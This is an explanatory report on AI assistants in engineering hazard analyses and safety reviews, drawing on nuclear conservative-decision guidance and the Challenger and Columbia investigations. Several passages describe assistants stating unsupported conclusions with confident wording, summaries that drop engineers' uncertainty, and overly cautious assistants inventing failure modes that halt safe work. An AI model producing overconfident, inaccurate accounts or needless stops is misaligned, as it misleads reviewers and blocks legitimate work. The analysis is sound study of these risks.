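# Persuasive AI Assistants in Engineering Safety Reviews and Conservative Decision-Making

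## Safety reviews and the AI assistants that join them

A safety review is a meeting, or a series of meetings, in which engineers judge whether a plant, vehicle or other system is safe enough to build, start up or keep running. Chemical companies, carmakers, airlines and nuclear operators hold them under different names and rules. In the last few years, engineers have begun to use AI assistants in these reviews. An AI assistant here means a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that drafts, summarises, answers questions or comments. It advises the team and does not control any equipment.

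Suppose six engineers must decide whether a modified chemical line can start up. They are reviewing a two-hundred-row analysis that an assistant drafted in twenty minutes. The prose is assured, and most rows end with a safeguard and the words "no action". The engineers can change any row, but they may not do so, and they may not think of the rows that are missing. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper, examines whether such a draft helps engineers find hazards or anchors their thinking to the draft's framing of the problem. The team needs to know whether the assistant moves its judgment away from the cautious choice, how this happens, and whether a different way of working would move it back.

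### How a hazard analysis runs

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, with a judgment of how serious each one is. Its most familiar form in the process industries is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The chemical company ICI laid the basis for the method in 1963, according to Haugen and Rausand's lecture slides, *HAZOP*, and engineers have since extended it to operating procedures and software.

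A HAZOP team has a leader, who should not be responsible for the process under study, and a secretary, who fills in the worksheet. The other members are a project engineer, a commissioning manager, a process engineer, an instrument or electrical engineer and a safety engineer, with operators and maintenance staff as needed. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *29 CFR 1910.119* (2016) requires employers who handle listed hazardous chemicals to include on the team at least one employee with experience of the particular process and one person who knows the review method.

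The team divides the plant into "nodes", such as a pipe or a vessel, and states what each node is meant to do. It then combines a guide word (no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than) with a physical quantity such as flow or temperature. For example, "no" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow". For each deviation, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences as if the active protection had failed, lists the safeguards, and decides whether to recommend anything.

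The US Department of Energy works through a real system in its handbook on process hazard analysis, DOE (2004). Nitrogen pressure pushes liquid hydrogen fluoride, which is corrosive and can kill on inhalation or skin contact, out of a cylinder and into a heated vaporizer. The gas goes on to a reactor that makes uranium tetrafluoride. The node is the supply line into the vaporizer, and this is how the example treats "no flow" there:

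| Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve closed, or vaporizer inlet plugged or frozen | The process downstream loses its supply; effects unknown | None known | Action item: find out the effects and what protection exists |
| Line rupture | Release of hydrogen fluoride; possible injuries or deaths | None | No action: unlikely event, piping protected against external impact |

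The team did not know what would happen with the valve closed, so it asked for more work. But it closed the row on the rupture, which lists possible deaths, with a reason of only a few words. That reason may well be sound, but it covers only impacts from outside, and hydrogen fluoride also corrodes metal. In a checklist analysis of the same system, the handbook notes that inspections may have to be more frequent because of corrosion. This is a partial example for teaching, and a real team might have covered corrosion in another row. Still, someone skimming the worksheet, which was written without AI, would have little reason to stop at that line.

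Managers make the final decision on the team's action items, and the US regulation requires the employer to resolve each recommendation and document how. A manager who works from the list of actions will not see the rows marked "no action".

These reviews are slow. DOE estimates that a large process takes one to four weeks to study and another two to six weeks to write up. The results also depend on who speaks. DOE says a HAZOP's success depends on members being free to express their views, and Haugen and Rausand list dominance by a few members and designers defending their own design among the pitfalls.

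### HARA, STPA and the design review

Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under the standard ISO 26262. Engineers take a malfunction, such as drive torque the driver did not request, and consider it in many driving situations. They use judgment to rate each situation for severity (how bad the injuries would be), exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved could avert the harm). A lookup table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A up to D, or into "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough. That level governs the safety requirements on everything designed afterwards. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAFARI* that a believable hazard description can accompany a wrong controllability rating, and the error then carries over into the safety level.

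System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) assumes that accidents can happen even when no part has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out the method in four steps: define the losses and hazards, diagram who or what controls what, find the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them. A control action, such as a command to an aircraft's wheel brakes, can be unsafe because it is given or not given, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists human confusion and flawed assumptions among the causes the method can uncover. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios,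 and gives this volume as a reason to let a language model write them.

In a design review, the designers present drawings, calculations, test results and usually the hazard analysis. Reviewers, ideally from outside the project, judge whether the design or change meets its safety requirements. The meeting produces a list of open items and a decision to go ahead, to go ahead once certain actions are closed, or to redo the work. US chemical plants have a similar process called the pre-startup safety review. Before hazardous chemicals enter a new facility, the employer must confirm that the construction matches the design specifications, adequate procedures are in place, the operators have finished their training, and the recommendations of the hazard analysis are resolved. Anything the hazard analysis left out is therefore likely to be missing from the later review as well.

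None of these methods comes with a set of correct answers to check against. Siddique gives the example of a robot arm that moves unexpectedly, which is a low-severity event in a supervised factory cell and a critical one in the home of an elderly person with dementia. He adds that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) for the same system. A team that doubts an assistant's row therefore has to redo the reasoning behind it.

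### Where an assistant can enter

In much of the published work, the assistant writes the first worksheet. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe a workflow that generates about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes, so that engineers can concentrate on critical review. For aviation, *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents a tool that drafts accident scenarios from incident reports submitted to NASA, which an analyst then sifts. In the STPA framework of Raeisdanaei and colleagues, an engineer dismisses the wrong entries and adds others. A human stays in charge in all these designs, but their task has changed from finding hazards to checking the assistant's draft. Siddique estimates, without having observed teams, that engineers who start from an AI draft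 spend 60 to 70 per cent of their effort verifying it.

Practitioners have the same worry. In Chemical Processing's *Can an AI Copilot Streamline HAZOPs?* (2025), a podcast interview, the process safety consultant Trish Kerin said she fears that a team given a pre-filled worksheet will think "it's there. That must be right." She suggested that the team work through the node first and look at the AI's version afterwards. There is some evidence that people revise drafts rather than simply accept them. *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (2026) reports that pairs of software designers often started from a model's output and then revised it; one designer noticed that an interface had no place for a photo and added one. But those designers could check the output against a written list of requirements, whereas a hazard team has no list of hazards to check against because its job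 is to produce that list.

An assistant can also answer questions while the team works. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, tried this early with ChatGPT. They called it "co-hazard analysis", in which an analyst questions the model to draw out possible causes of a hazard. Slides from Purdue University describe a chat assistant that engineers can ask in plain language about past hazard analyses. David Jamieson, whose firm Salus builds such tools, said in the same podcast that the ideal assistant would be like having the best engineer you ever worked with sitting on your shoulder, bringing up a forgotten incident or an action still open on the system. An assistant like that is appealing, but it would also have a lot of influence on the team.

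Even summarising, which looks like an assistant's most harmless job, can introduce errors. Purdue University's *HAZOP Automation/Augmentation with AI* proposes that software transcribe the meeting and that a model condense the discussion of, for example, the consequence of a closed outlet valve into a hundred words for the worksheet. The slides warn that such tools mis-transcribe technical language. More subtly, a summary could omit an engineer's uncertainty. If an engineer says that the relief valve would probably cope, though nobody has checked it for this case, the summary might read "relief valve provides protection". An assistant that helps with facilitation can also influence the review, because whoever proposes the questions steers the discussion. Jamieson's *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes an early Salus tool that gave the person chairing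 the study a list of likely questions and relevant past incidents.

Lastly, the assistant can criticise an analysis that people have finished. Much of this work concerns assurance cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe. They can be very long. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites one for air traffic control with more than 500 pages and nearly 400 supporting documents. Engineers call an objection to such a case a "defeater", and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) draws on 171 that a model generated for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Human raters found some of them vague about what was wrong or where. Vague objections waste time, and a team that gets many of them may stop reading. Still, an assistant used this way at least pushes people towards doubt, unless it finds nothing.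 Jamieson described a tool for offshore wells that checks finished risk assessments so that managers know they have passed a "pre-screen", and such a pass can reassure people more than it should.

Siddique argues that the order of work matters more than the capability of the tool. He says the same assistant can narrow a team's search if it goes first, but widen it if the engineers finish their own analysis and then ask it what they missed. He derives this from a mathematical model, not from watching teams, but Kerin gives much the same advice based on practice.

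### Confident text and the errors it can cause

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats. The model learns to compute these probabilities from a very large body of writing, and its developers then train it further, partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. This process does not guarantee that the model's wording will be less certain when the evidence is weaker. A model can describe a relief valve that does not exist in the same confident wording as one that does. Developers can train it to write "consequences unknown" more often, but how well that works has to be tested. Many assistants now search documents before they answer, which gives the reader a source to check, but the model still generates its statements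 about those documents in the same way.

Jamieson reports that his early HAZOP tool made two kinds of mistake. It listed failure modes that were not credible, and it drew conclusions that the information it had could not support. The unsupported conclusions are more worrying for a review because they fill cells where a careful team would have written "unknown". In the hydrogen fluoride example, writing "unknown" led to the action item.

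Fluency is how smoothly a text reads, regardless of the quality of its evidence. Calibration is how closely a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about nine in ten of the statements that a well-calibrated adviser makes with 90 per cent confidence are true. Wu and colleagues found that models that wrote plausible hazard narratives also gave weak risk ratings, an example of fluency without reliability.

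Reviewers can err by judging an unsafe condition safe (a false clearance) or by halting or delaying something that was safe enough (a needless stop). Safety practice treats false clearances as more serious because they can kill people, whereas needless stops cost money and frustrate those involved.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and it causes two kinds of error. If the assistant's worksheet leaves out corrosion and the team therefore never considers it, the team has made an omission error. If the worksheet lists a relief valve that the line does not have, and the team relies on that valve, the team has made a commission error. Both of these would end in a false clearance. Shutting the line down over a failure mode the assistant invented is also a commission error, but it results in a needless stop. Automation bias can therefore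 lead to either outcome, depending on the assistant's output, and an overly cautious assistant could make a review more cautious than it would otherwise be.

No published experiment seems to have put an assistant into an expert safety review and measured which way the decisions moved. The evidence comes from neighbouring work, and each kind of it can answer a narrower question:

- Nuclear guidance: what counts as a cautious decision, and who has to make the case?
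- Accident investigations: how did engineers talk themselves out of caution before there was any AI in the room?
- Tests of language models on hazard analysis: how often are the drafts wrong, and do they lean towards clearing or stopping?
- Experiments on automation bias: how readily do people, including experts, follow a wrong aid?
- Experiments on wording and persuasion: does a confident tone change what readers believe when the content stays the same?
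- Experiments on groups: does discussion catch an assistant's error or spread it?
- Mathematical models: what would these effects add up to in a whole review?
- Deployments at nuclear plants and regulators: which of these jobs do organisations actually give to assistants, and with what checks?

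## What nuclear guidance means by a conservative decision

In the nuclear industry, a conservative decision keeps or restores safety margin when people do not fully understand a situation, even if the rules would let them carry on. The word has a different meaning for calculations, which engineers often call conservative when the inputs are pessimistic. The industry's guidance describes conservative decisions in enough detail that one can use it to judge whether an AI assistant has moved a team towards caution or away from it.

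### From accidents to a common language

The present wording goes back to *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators set up to raise their own standards. INPO staff developed eight principles with an advisory group drawn mostly from power companies. They had in mind the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and the degraded reactor vessel head discovered in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO thought the decisions behind such events could usually be traced to assumptions shared within the organisation involved. Under the fourth principle, staff should act conservatively "when understanding is incomplete" and distinguish "allowable" choices from prudent ones.

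The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had its own terms, and the two sets confused people at the plants. Between December 2011 and January 2013, the NRC held four public workshops to merge them. Panelists sorted the terms under the nine traits in the Commission's 2011 policy statement on safety culture, added decision-making as a tenth, and defined 40 attributes. The industry published the result first, in INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012). The NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language* (NUREG-2165) followed in 2014 with examples of each attribute.

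This language is still in use. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) issued its own *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2013) under the same title, and Paks II Ltd., the company behind Hungary's new reactors, bases its list on WANO's text. The NRC still expects everyone in regulated nuclear work to foster these traits, according to the web page for its *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, which the agency last reviewed in December 2025. In *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2025), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses a different model, but one of its six dimensions is "Challenge". In *Sustaining Operational Excellence at Nuclear Power Plants*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told plants under pressure from cheap gas and subsidised renewables to preserve every aspect of a healthy safety culture while they cut costs.

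None of this guidance is legally binding. The NRC describes its report as "not a statement of policy" and notes that binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. An incautious choice that meets those requirements breaks no rule, but NRC inspectors may still take an interest, because the agency has included safety culture in its oversight of power reactors since 2006, according to NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*.

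The guidance supports the norm with evidence from accidents and other plant events. INPO wrote in 2004 that its principles had "a strong basis in plant events", and in 2012 that shortfalls in the traits contribute significantly to such events. NRC training material lists non-conservative decision-making among the causes of Chernobyl. But investigators work backwards from an accident, so they find the incautious decisions that ended badly and have no reason to count the ones that did no harm, or the shutdowns that turned out to be needless. The guidance does not compare plants that follow the norm closely with plants that do not. INPO surveyed safety culture at nearly all US nuclear sites in 2010, and Morrow's 2012 evaluation for the NRC correlated the results, including scores on decision-making and questioning attitude, with plant performance. A correlation cannot establish that cautious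 decisions made a plant safer, though, since good management could produce both the caution and the better performance. Researchers can use the guidance to judge whether an assistant pushed a decision away from what the industry asks for, but they cannot use the guidance or the survey to determine how many accidents that would cause.

### The attributes an assistant could affect

INPO and the NRC wrote these attributes for people, years before engineers could consult language models, so applying them to an assistant takes some inference. Four of the attributes and a warning INPO gave in 2004 matter most here.

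Under the attribute DM.2, "Conservative Bias", people should prefer "prudent choices over those that are simply allowable". They should also establish that an action is, in INPO's wording, "safe in order to proceed, rather than unsafe in order to stop". This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, so the team stops if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In the NRC's examples, managers should shut a reactor down when its condition is uncertain, as well as when a procedure requires it, and individuals "do not rationalize assumptions for the sake of completing a task".

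An assistant could weaken both parts. A model that searches documents is good at finding what is allowable, because the limit is written down and the model can quote it. Documents seldom cover whether it is wise to run a machine just below that limit. A team that consults the assistant may therefore get a firm answer about what is allowable and treat the harder question of what is wise as settled. The assistant can also shift the burden of proof. If it has filled most rows of a worksheet with "no action", an engineer who wants something done must argue against a finished entry, so the burden falls on the person who wants to stop. A developer could reverse this by having the assistant mark every row "not yet shown safe" until someone enters the evidence.

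DM.3 calls for "single-point accountability", meaning that one identifiable person answers for each important safety decision. At a US plant, the licensed operators on shift have the authority to put the plant in a safe condition when something unexpected happens, and a designated senior operator decides whether a piece of equipment can still do its safety job. INPO added in 2004 that managers in the line of command are "the only source of direction". Review boards and outside advisers may inform them but may not dilute their authority. By that standard, an assistant is one more adviser. But if the senior operator declares a pump fit for service because the assistant's summary described it that way, the operator has not really made the judgment, even though the plant still has one accountable person and an auditor would find the right signature.

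QA.2 says "Individuals stop when faced with uncertain conditions". INPO's 2004 version was more absolute: "Personnel do not proceed in the face of uncertainty." Nobody could run a plant by following that literally, because engineers are always uncertain about something. QA.2 adds that people evaluate and manage the risks before they go on, so the stop is a pause to find out more. In the NRC's example, staff who see an abnormal reading should investigate it thoroughly before work continues, rather than assume that the instrument is faulty.

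This attribute works only if somebody notices that they are uncertain. If an operator asks why a reading looks odd, a language model can suggest a plausible cause in seconds, such as sensor drift, and having an explanation can feel like understanding. The operator may then stop feeling uncertain before anyone has checked the sensor, without knowingly breaking the rule. An assistant that instead listed four possible causes, with a test to tell them apart, would make it clear that the cause was still unknown.

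Under QA.3, people should challenge assumptions and offer opposing views when they think something is wrong. The NRC expects leaders to invite such challenges and managers to question justifications that give too little weight to safety. In 2004 INPO also told plants to use "diversity of thought and intellectual curiosity" to avoid "group-think", in which team members stop voicing doubts because everyone seems to agree. The 2012 attributes on questioning and decision-making no longer mention groupthink, though they still encourage differing opinions. The older warning is relevant to AI assistants because six engineers who all prepared with the same one may arrive with the same framing and blind spots, and so may not bring six independent views. On the other hand, a junior engineer who would hesitate to contradict the plant manager might find it easier to contradict software, or to read out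 its objection.

### The rule in numbers

Neither INPO nor the NRC turns DM.2 into a formula, but a simple one makes it exact. Let D be the cost of stopping and H the cost of an accident, in the same units and with deaths and contamination included. Let p be the probability that carrying on leads to the accident, and assume for now that stopping removes the danger. Stopping costs D for certain. Carrying on costs p × H on average. Expected cost therefore favours carrying on when

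p < D/H

A conservative rule keeps the threshold D/H, but the team carries on only if the upper end of the plausible range for p lies below it. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, since they must rule out values of p at or above the threshold, not merely argue that a lower value is more likely.

In an invented case, a pump that a reactor's safety depends on vibrates a little more each day. The readings are still within the permitted limit, and mechanics could repair the pump during the next planned outage, three weeks away. An accident would be 200 times as bad as an unplanned shutdown, so the threshold is 1/200, or 0.5 per cent. The engineers' best estimate of p over the three weeks is 0.3 per cent, but they cannot exclude a value as high as 2 per cent.

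| Value of p | Average cost of running on | Cost of stopping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (best estimate) | 0.6 | 1 | Run |
| 0.5% (threshold) | 1 | 1 | Equal |
| 2% (upper end) | 4 | 1 | Stop |

Applying the expected-cost rule to the best estimate means running, whereas the conservative rule means stopping. Stopping wastes an average of 0.4 units if the true figure is 0.3 per cent, but running wastes an average of 3 units if it is 2 per cent.

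An economist would object that a team should average over its uncertainty before it uses the expected-cost rule. Suppose the engineers think p is probably 0.3 per cent but could be 2 per cent. Once the chance of the higher figure exceeds about 12 per cent, the average value of p passes 0.5 per cent, and the team should also stop under the expected-cost rule. The two rules therefore give different answers only when the team considers the higher figure unlikely, or cannot say how likely it is. DM.2 seems most useful in the second situation, because engineers who cannot estimate the probability of the higher figure are easily tempted to treat that probability as zero.

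The rule's weakness is that someone has to choose the upper end of the range. The guidance does not specify whether this should be the value with a one-in-twenty chance of being exceeded, the value with a one-in-a-hundred chance, or the worst that anyone in the room can imagine. A nervous team can raise it until it justifies any stop, and an impatient team can lower it to avoid stopping. An assistant that persuaded the engineers to lower it from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent would reverse the decision even though the pump had not changed.

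A third choice may be to have a specialist examine the vibration, at a cost of, say, 0.1, to narrow the range. If the upper end then fell below 0.5 per cent, the team could run the pump under either rule. The NRC describes a similar approach under QA.2, where staff stop work, consult equipment experts and resolve the condition before continuing.

### Risks of stopping and stacked margins

The calculation assumed that stopping is safe, which is not always true. A reactor keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling, possibly from the pump in question. Repairs can also expose workers to radiation. The International Nuclear Safety Group's *A Framework for an Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making Process* (2011), written by experts who advise on reactor safety under the IAEA, warns that "measures to reduce one risk may raise others". The group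 reports that plants significantly reduced radiation exposure when they used risk estimates to decide which parts to inspect, partly because they dropped unnecessary precautionary work in high-radiation areas.

If stopping carries its own probability s of the same accident, the threshold rises from D/H to D/H + s. With s at 0.1 per cent, the threshold for the pump becomes 0.6 per cent, and the conservative rule still means stopping it. With s at 1.6 per cent, the threshold becomes 2.1 per cent, just above the upper end of the range for running, so the rule now means running the pump.

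This objection defeats the slogan "when in doubt, stop", but DM.2 does not quite say that. A shutdown is also a proposed action, and someone should establish that it is safe. INPO asks operators to place the plant "in a safe condition", which could sometimes mean holding it steady. But if both options have wide ranges, the team can't use the rule to identify the cautious one and has to compare the two risks directly. The objection is also much weaker for reviews done before anything runs. If the six engineers delay the start-up of their modified chemical line by a week, they will usually lose money and little else.

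A second criticism is that margins mislead when people stack them. Suppose the engineers reached their 2 per cent by multiplying three pessimistic figures:

| Step towards the accident | Best estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| The pump fails within three weeks | 10% | 20% |
| The backup pump is unavailable | 15% | 25% |
| Operators fail to restore cooling in time | 20% | 40% |
| All three together | 0.3% | 2% |

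If each upper figure has a one-in-twenty chance of being too low, and the three errors are independent, the chance that all three are too low at once is one in 8,000, so the 2 per cent is far more pessimistic than it looks. If the engineers instead assume that each error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and combine the three distributions, the result with a one-in-twenty chance of being too low is about 0.9 per cent.

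That is less than half the original figure but above the threshold of 0.5, so the conservative rule still requires stopping. The critics are right about the number, but in this case it does not change the decision. The errors may not be independent. A plant that has neglected one pump may also have neglected the backup and the operators' training, which would make 2 per cent realistic again.

Hidden padding can also lead to too little caution. Reviewers who know that an analysis contains pessimistic assumptions may argue for carrying on because it has plenty of margin. Unless someone has recorded how much margin each step added, nobody can tell when the team has used it up.

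### Risk-informed regulation and the 2026 overhaul

Regulators have developed an alternative, risk-informed decision-making, that answers some of these complaints. It combines fixed safety rules with probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how often different combinations of failures would cause an accident. The International Nuclear Safety Group wants such decisions to protect safety "without unduly limiting the conduct of operation". It calls for best-estimate inputs in the probabilistic part and says there should be "no bias in the final decision". IAEA's *Considerations on Performing Integrated Risk Informed Decision Making* (2020) adds that the early rules put most emphasis on worst-case events, which was not enough to ensure a balanced approach to safety.

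The group's "no bias" position and the "Conservative Bias" attribute are closer than their wording suggests. The group also requires decisions to maintain safety margins and defence in depth (successive barriers, so that one failure does not cause a release), and it keeps conservative assumptions in the analysis of accidents a plant must be designed to withstand. It prefers results shown as distributions rather than single numbers. Its strong argument for caution is that existing analyses had failed to predict some serious events, since analysts can leave out scenarios they did not think of or did not find conceivable. The attribute just before DM.2, in turn, calls for the use of risk insights where appropriate. A team can satisfy both positions by estimating each input honestly, writing down the range, and applying its caution once, at the decision, where everyone can see it.

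The group's report begins with a test that can be stricter than comparing expected costs. Under the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", a plant should adopt a safety measure unless the effort is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Shutting down for the pump costs 1 and, on the best estimate, prevents an average loss of 0.6. The cost is about 1.7 times the benefit, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate, so this test favours shutting down without relying on the 2 per cent.

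The IAEA says the formal process is "not intended for routine decisions", because assembling and weighing all the information takes effort. It can also be too slow. An operator who notices the vibration at three in the morning cannot convene a panel of specialists, so DM.2 provides a default to follow until the specialists arrive.

The US government has now adopted the criticism of excessive caution as policy. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC (2026) responded on 1 July with *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal that would amend eight parts of the federal code. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said it "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* puts the possible savings for the industry at up to $1.86 billion.

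Two of its 17 measures directly affect safety reviews, as Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes them. One would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The other covers changes that a plant wants to make without asking the NRC first. Operators could use probabilistic results, such as the estimated frequency of reactor core damage, to show that a change brings no "more than minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. The NRC says this would supplement the existing fixed requirements, not replace them. In a separate proposal, the agency would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely on explicit limits. Its officials argue that the old standard produced excessive conservatism at very low doses, and Nieh says the aim is to make regulation clearer without reducing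 safety.

The large proposal is not yet in force. Nieh told reporters in July that the commission would probably review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that on 22 October the agency finalised a narrower rule, which lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. In November the agency announced that its independent committee of reactor experts would concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues, a change the committee's chairman supported in the statement carried by Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The change may well direct scarce expertise to where it matters, but someone must decide beforehand which issues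 are significant.

Even groups that want reform have asked for limits on it. Miranda McGuire, commenting for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wrote that the NRC must keep guardrails while it becomes more efficient. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) warned Congress and the administration not to damage public confidence in the agency's independent oversight.

The overhaul would mostly change what the rules allow, while DM.2 concerns how people choose among the allowed options. A plant could therefore accept every new freedom and still decide conservatively. But if regulators remove margin from the rules, an allowable choice may be closer to unsafe, and more of the plant's safety will depend on its staff's prudence. Operators would also decide more questions themselves, including whether a risk is credible enough to analyse and whether a change is minor enough to make without approval.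 An engineer might ask an assistant to draft these judgments, and a well-written paragraph explaining why an event is not credible could remove that event from the review.

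## Accident investigations of reviews that set caution aside

When engineers talked themselves out of caution and a disaster or near-disaster followed, official investigators sometimes collected the slides, emails, recordings and testimony. Their reports trace the group's judgment almost hour by hour. The four cases here come from space flight, nuclear regulation and military aviation. None involved AI, but they show problems that already existed in the kind of meeting an assistant would now join.

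### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA held a teleconference with Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, about launching Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Two rubber O-rings in each booster joint kept hot gas from escaping. The first ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second of ignition, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would move too slowly. Bench tests suggested that the second ring could seal the joint if the first failed during roughly the first 170 milliseconds, but was less dependable after that.

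Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. After that flight, engineers had found jet-black grease between the O-rings, a sign that hot gas had passed the first one. Testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how Thiokol came to abandon the recommendation. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify his concern, and he could not, though he had been trying to get data on cold rubber since October. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but in a test device, not a real joint. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

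Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued again, using a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they could not persuade the others. A senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that the company returned to the call, said the temperature data were inconclusive, and therefore recommended a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

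Under the nuclear industry's DM.2, inconclusive evidence would have been a reason to wait. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until days later. Nobody could have met the new demand. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held even on the day of the accident, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

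The officials with the final say on the launch never heard about the argument. Mulloy telephoned one of them, Arnold Aldrich, that night about the weather in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings. He considered the matter resolved at his own level. Aldrich could not have learned of the problem from the written record either. Mulloy's project had waived a launch constraint over the O-rings six times in a row, and the readiness documents for this flight did not mention the problem.

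The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall center, the Commission saw the accident as predictable and held that managers had failed to prevent it although they knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Over several years, she wrote, engineers and managers together had accepted a little more O-ring damage after each flight, each time for a technical reason that seemed sound. She called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the people on the teleconference judged Thiokol's case by their usual standards, which favoured numerical evidence, and found it weak.

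Some of the testimony supports Vaughan. Mulloy maintained afterwards that no launch rule had required him to tell his superiors, and Hardy said that anyone who wanted to speak could do so. But Lund and Boisjoly both said that the usual roles had been reversed, which is hard to reconcile with a routine review. The two accounts are consistent if NASA demanded its normal quality of evidence, but from the people opposing the launch. The dispute matters for AI because each explanation calls for a different remedy. An assistant that passed warnings to senior managers would help if lower-level managers had suppressed a clear one. But if sincere people had come to regard the damage as normal, an assistant that learned from their documents would probably classify it as normal too.

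### Columbia

Seventeen years later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and formed a team to assess it. They used Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles themselves. The engineers discounted the result because Crater usually overpredicted damage and ignored a tougher layer at the base of each tile. But its test data covered pieces of foam of about 3 cubic inches, and they estimated this one at 1,920, which is 640 times as large. (Investigators later put the ratio at 400.)

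The engineers' briefing put this mismatch at the bottom of a slide headed "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) includes a critique of the slide by Edward Tufte, an expert on the presentation of information. The title referred to the choice of test models, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the wing was safe. Tufte counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone aboard. He suggested a heading about how the models were irrelevant. The slide is also a real example of hidden padding, since the engineers relied on a safety margin that nobody had measured for debris of this size.

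The uncertainty shrank further as the findings moved upwards on 24 January:

| Stage | What remained of the doubts |
|---|---|
| Engineers' briefing, 7 a.m., 40 minutes | Five damage scenarios; point of impact unknown; Crater used far outside its data |
| Spoken summary to the mission managers, about an hour later, three minutes | "a lot of uncertainty" about size, location and angle; no charts |
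| Control room log, 8:59 a.m. | Apparently no safety issue; tile repairs likely after landing |
| Official minutes of the managers' meeting | No mention of the strike |

The engineers had wanted military photographs of the wing, which might have shown whether the strike had damaged it. NASA staff approached the military, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, ended the effort within 90 minutes. She had asked who had a "requirement" for the pictures, but never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike. According to notes the Board obtained, she said that nothing could be done about any damage and that the program did not want to spend the resources. Turning the shuttle for the photographs would also have interrupted its experiments. The engineers then had to prove that they needed the pictures, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage. The Board wrote that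 NASA had "inverted this burden of proof".

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, and its crew of seven died. Nobody had established that the crew could not be saved, and a later NASA study found that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage within the first week of the mission.

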